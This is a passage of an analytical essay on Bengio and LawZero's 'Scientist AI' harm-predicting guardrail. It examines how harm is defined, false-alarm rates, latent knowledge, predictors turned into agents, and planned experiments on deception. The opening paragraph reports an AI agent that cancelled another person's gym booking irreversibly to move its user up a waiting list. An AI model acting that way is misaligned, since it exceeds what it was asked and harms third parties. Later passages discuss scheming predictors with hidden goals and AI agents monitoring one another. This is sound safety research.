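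Something similar has happened with a real AI agent. Lu and Bengio recount that an Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's places in the booking system, and it removed the person at the front. The man told it to undo this at once, but it couldn't restore the booking. A guardrail that covered only injuries and stolen money could have correctly predicted that there would be neither.

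### Asking what people would call harmful

The designers could avoid many such gaps by defining *H* more broadly, for example as "most patients would call this harmful if someone described it to them". This is a question about people's opinions, and a predictor trained on a vast record of what people say should be good at answering it. LawZero says its training produces a predictor that is neither a sycophant nor a schemer, and that can forecast whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

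This is a strong defence. If it works, the designers don't need to foresee the kiosk, and the predictor needs no values of its own. The wording also fits how the system treats moral claims. Bengio and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing, but "most patients would call this harmful" is true or false whatever one thinks about ethics.

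The designers still have to decide whose opinion counts. The kiosk humiliates 3,000 of the hospital's 60,000 patients and shortens the queue for everyone. A predictor could correctly give a 20% probability that most patients would call it harmful and a 95% probability that most of those 3,000 would. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a listener objected after the talk that a system that judges which actions to allow must know something about human values. Bengio replied that society should decide what is right and wrong, preferably democratically. Voters would then have to choose which of these questions the predictor should answer.

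They could be cautious and refer an action to a person if any of 20 groups would probably call it harmful. But if each group's forecast gave a false alarm for 2% of harmless actions, and the alarms were independent, people would have to review about a third of all harmless actions. That might be acceptable for rare and important decisions, such as installing a kiosk, but not for the thousands of small ones an agent makes every day.

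A predictor without hidden goals would be valuable even if the definition of harm were imperfect. If the council learns that it forgot about humiliation, it can add a question, and an honest predictor will answer it. If the predictor slanted its answers toward a hidden goal, the council couldn't trust the new answer or any of the old ones. Bengio made a similar point when he told 80,000 Hours that using today's AI agents to monitor one another is like relying on a prison guard who might be corrupt. An incomplete list is also easier to fix than a hidden goal, because anyone can read the list and say what is missing.

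### Hidden knowledge and other objections

A predictor could also have information about a harm and fail to report it. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio claims that his approach can be safe without fully solving it. In his 2025 talk, he argued that a well-trained predictor may give an uncertain answer when it could have worked out the right one, but won't give a confident answer that is false. If the guardrail blocks actions whenever the answer is uncertain, this failure makes the system less useful but not less safe.

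Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio asks whether the Bayesian posterior probability that the kiosk will cause harm is below 1%, rather than whether it will cause harm. This question already has a definite answer, because the data and the starting beliefs determine the posterior. With enough data and computing power, the predictor should learn to answer such questions reliably, and the guardrail can act on the answers.

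This depends on the predictor's words keeping their ordinary meanings. The facts in its training data come mostly from mathematics, computer programs and science, while most of what it learns about harm comes from what people say. The hope is that it will learn the difference between "this is true" and "someone said this" from the first group of subjects and apply it to harm. The paper lists this as an assumption to test. When another listener asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he mentioned the risk that the meanings would drift, which he thought shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule out. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

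Rob Wiblin, interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised an older criticism, that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each action is to achieve a goal, then take the one with the highest probability. Bengio agreed, and plans to build agents this way himself. The danger is that the agent's search will find the guardrail's mistakes, like the ten harmful plans that the council missed. He proposes training the agent and guardrail together and keeping the agent away from cases where the guardrail is uncertain. This should help with mistakes the guardrail is uncertain about, but it wouldn't have stopped the kiosk, because the guardrail wasn't uncertain about anything on its list.

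### Tests so far

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built. Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two planned comparisons. In one, researchers would use the new method to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about ten billion adjustable numbers, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would use the method to continue training a larger existing model. This would cost much less than starting from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply. They hope to show that the method reduces deception without reducing ability.

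Bengio said that most of the openly available models the team tried scored worse on standard tests after a little further training on anything at all. He suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training might therefore be weak evidence that the method itself makes models less capable.

Neither comparison would show how often a guardrail misses a harm because nobody asked about it. Researchers could measure this by giving a sample of approved actions to people who hadn't seen the definition of *H* and asking them to look for harms. The researchers could then ask the predictor about each harm found. If it answered correctly, the fault would be in the definition; otherwise, the predictor would need better data or more training.
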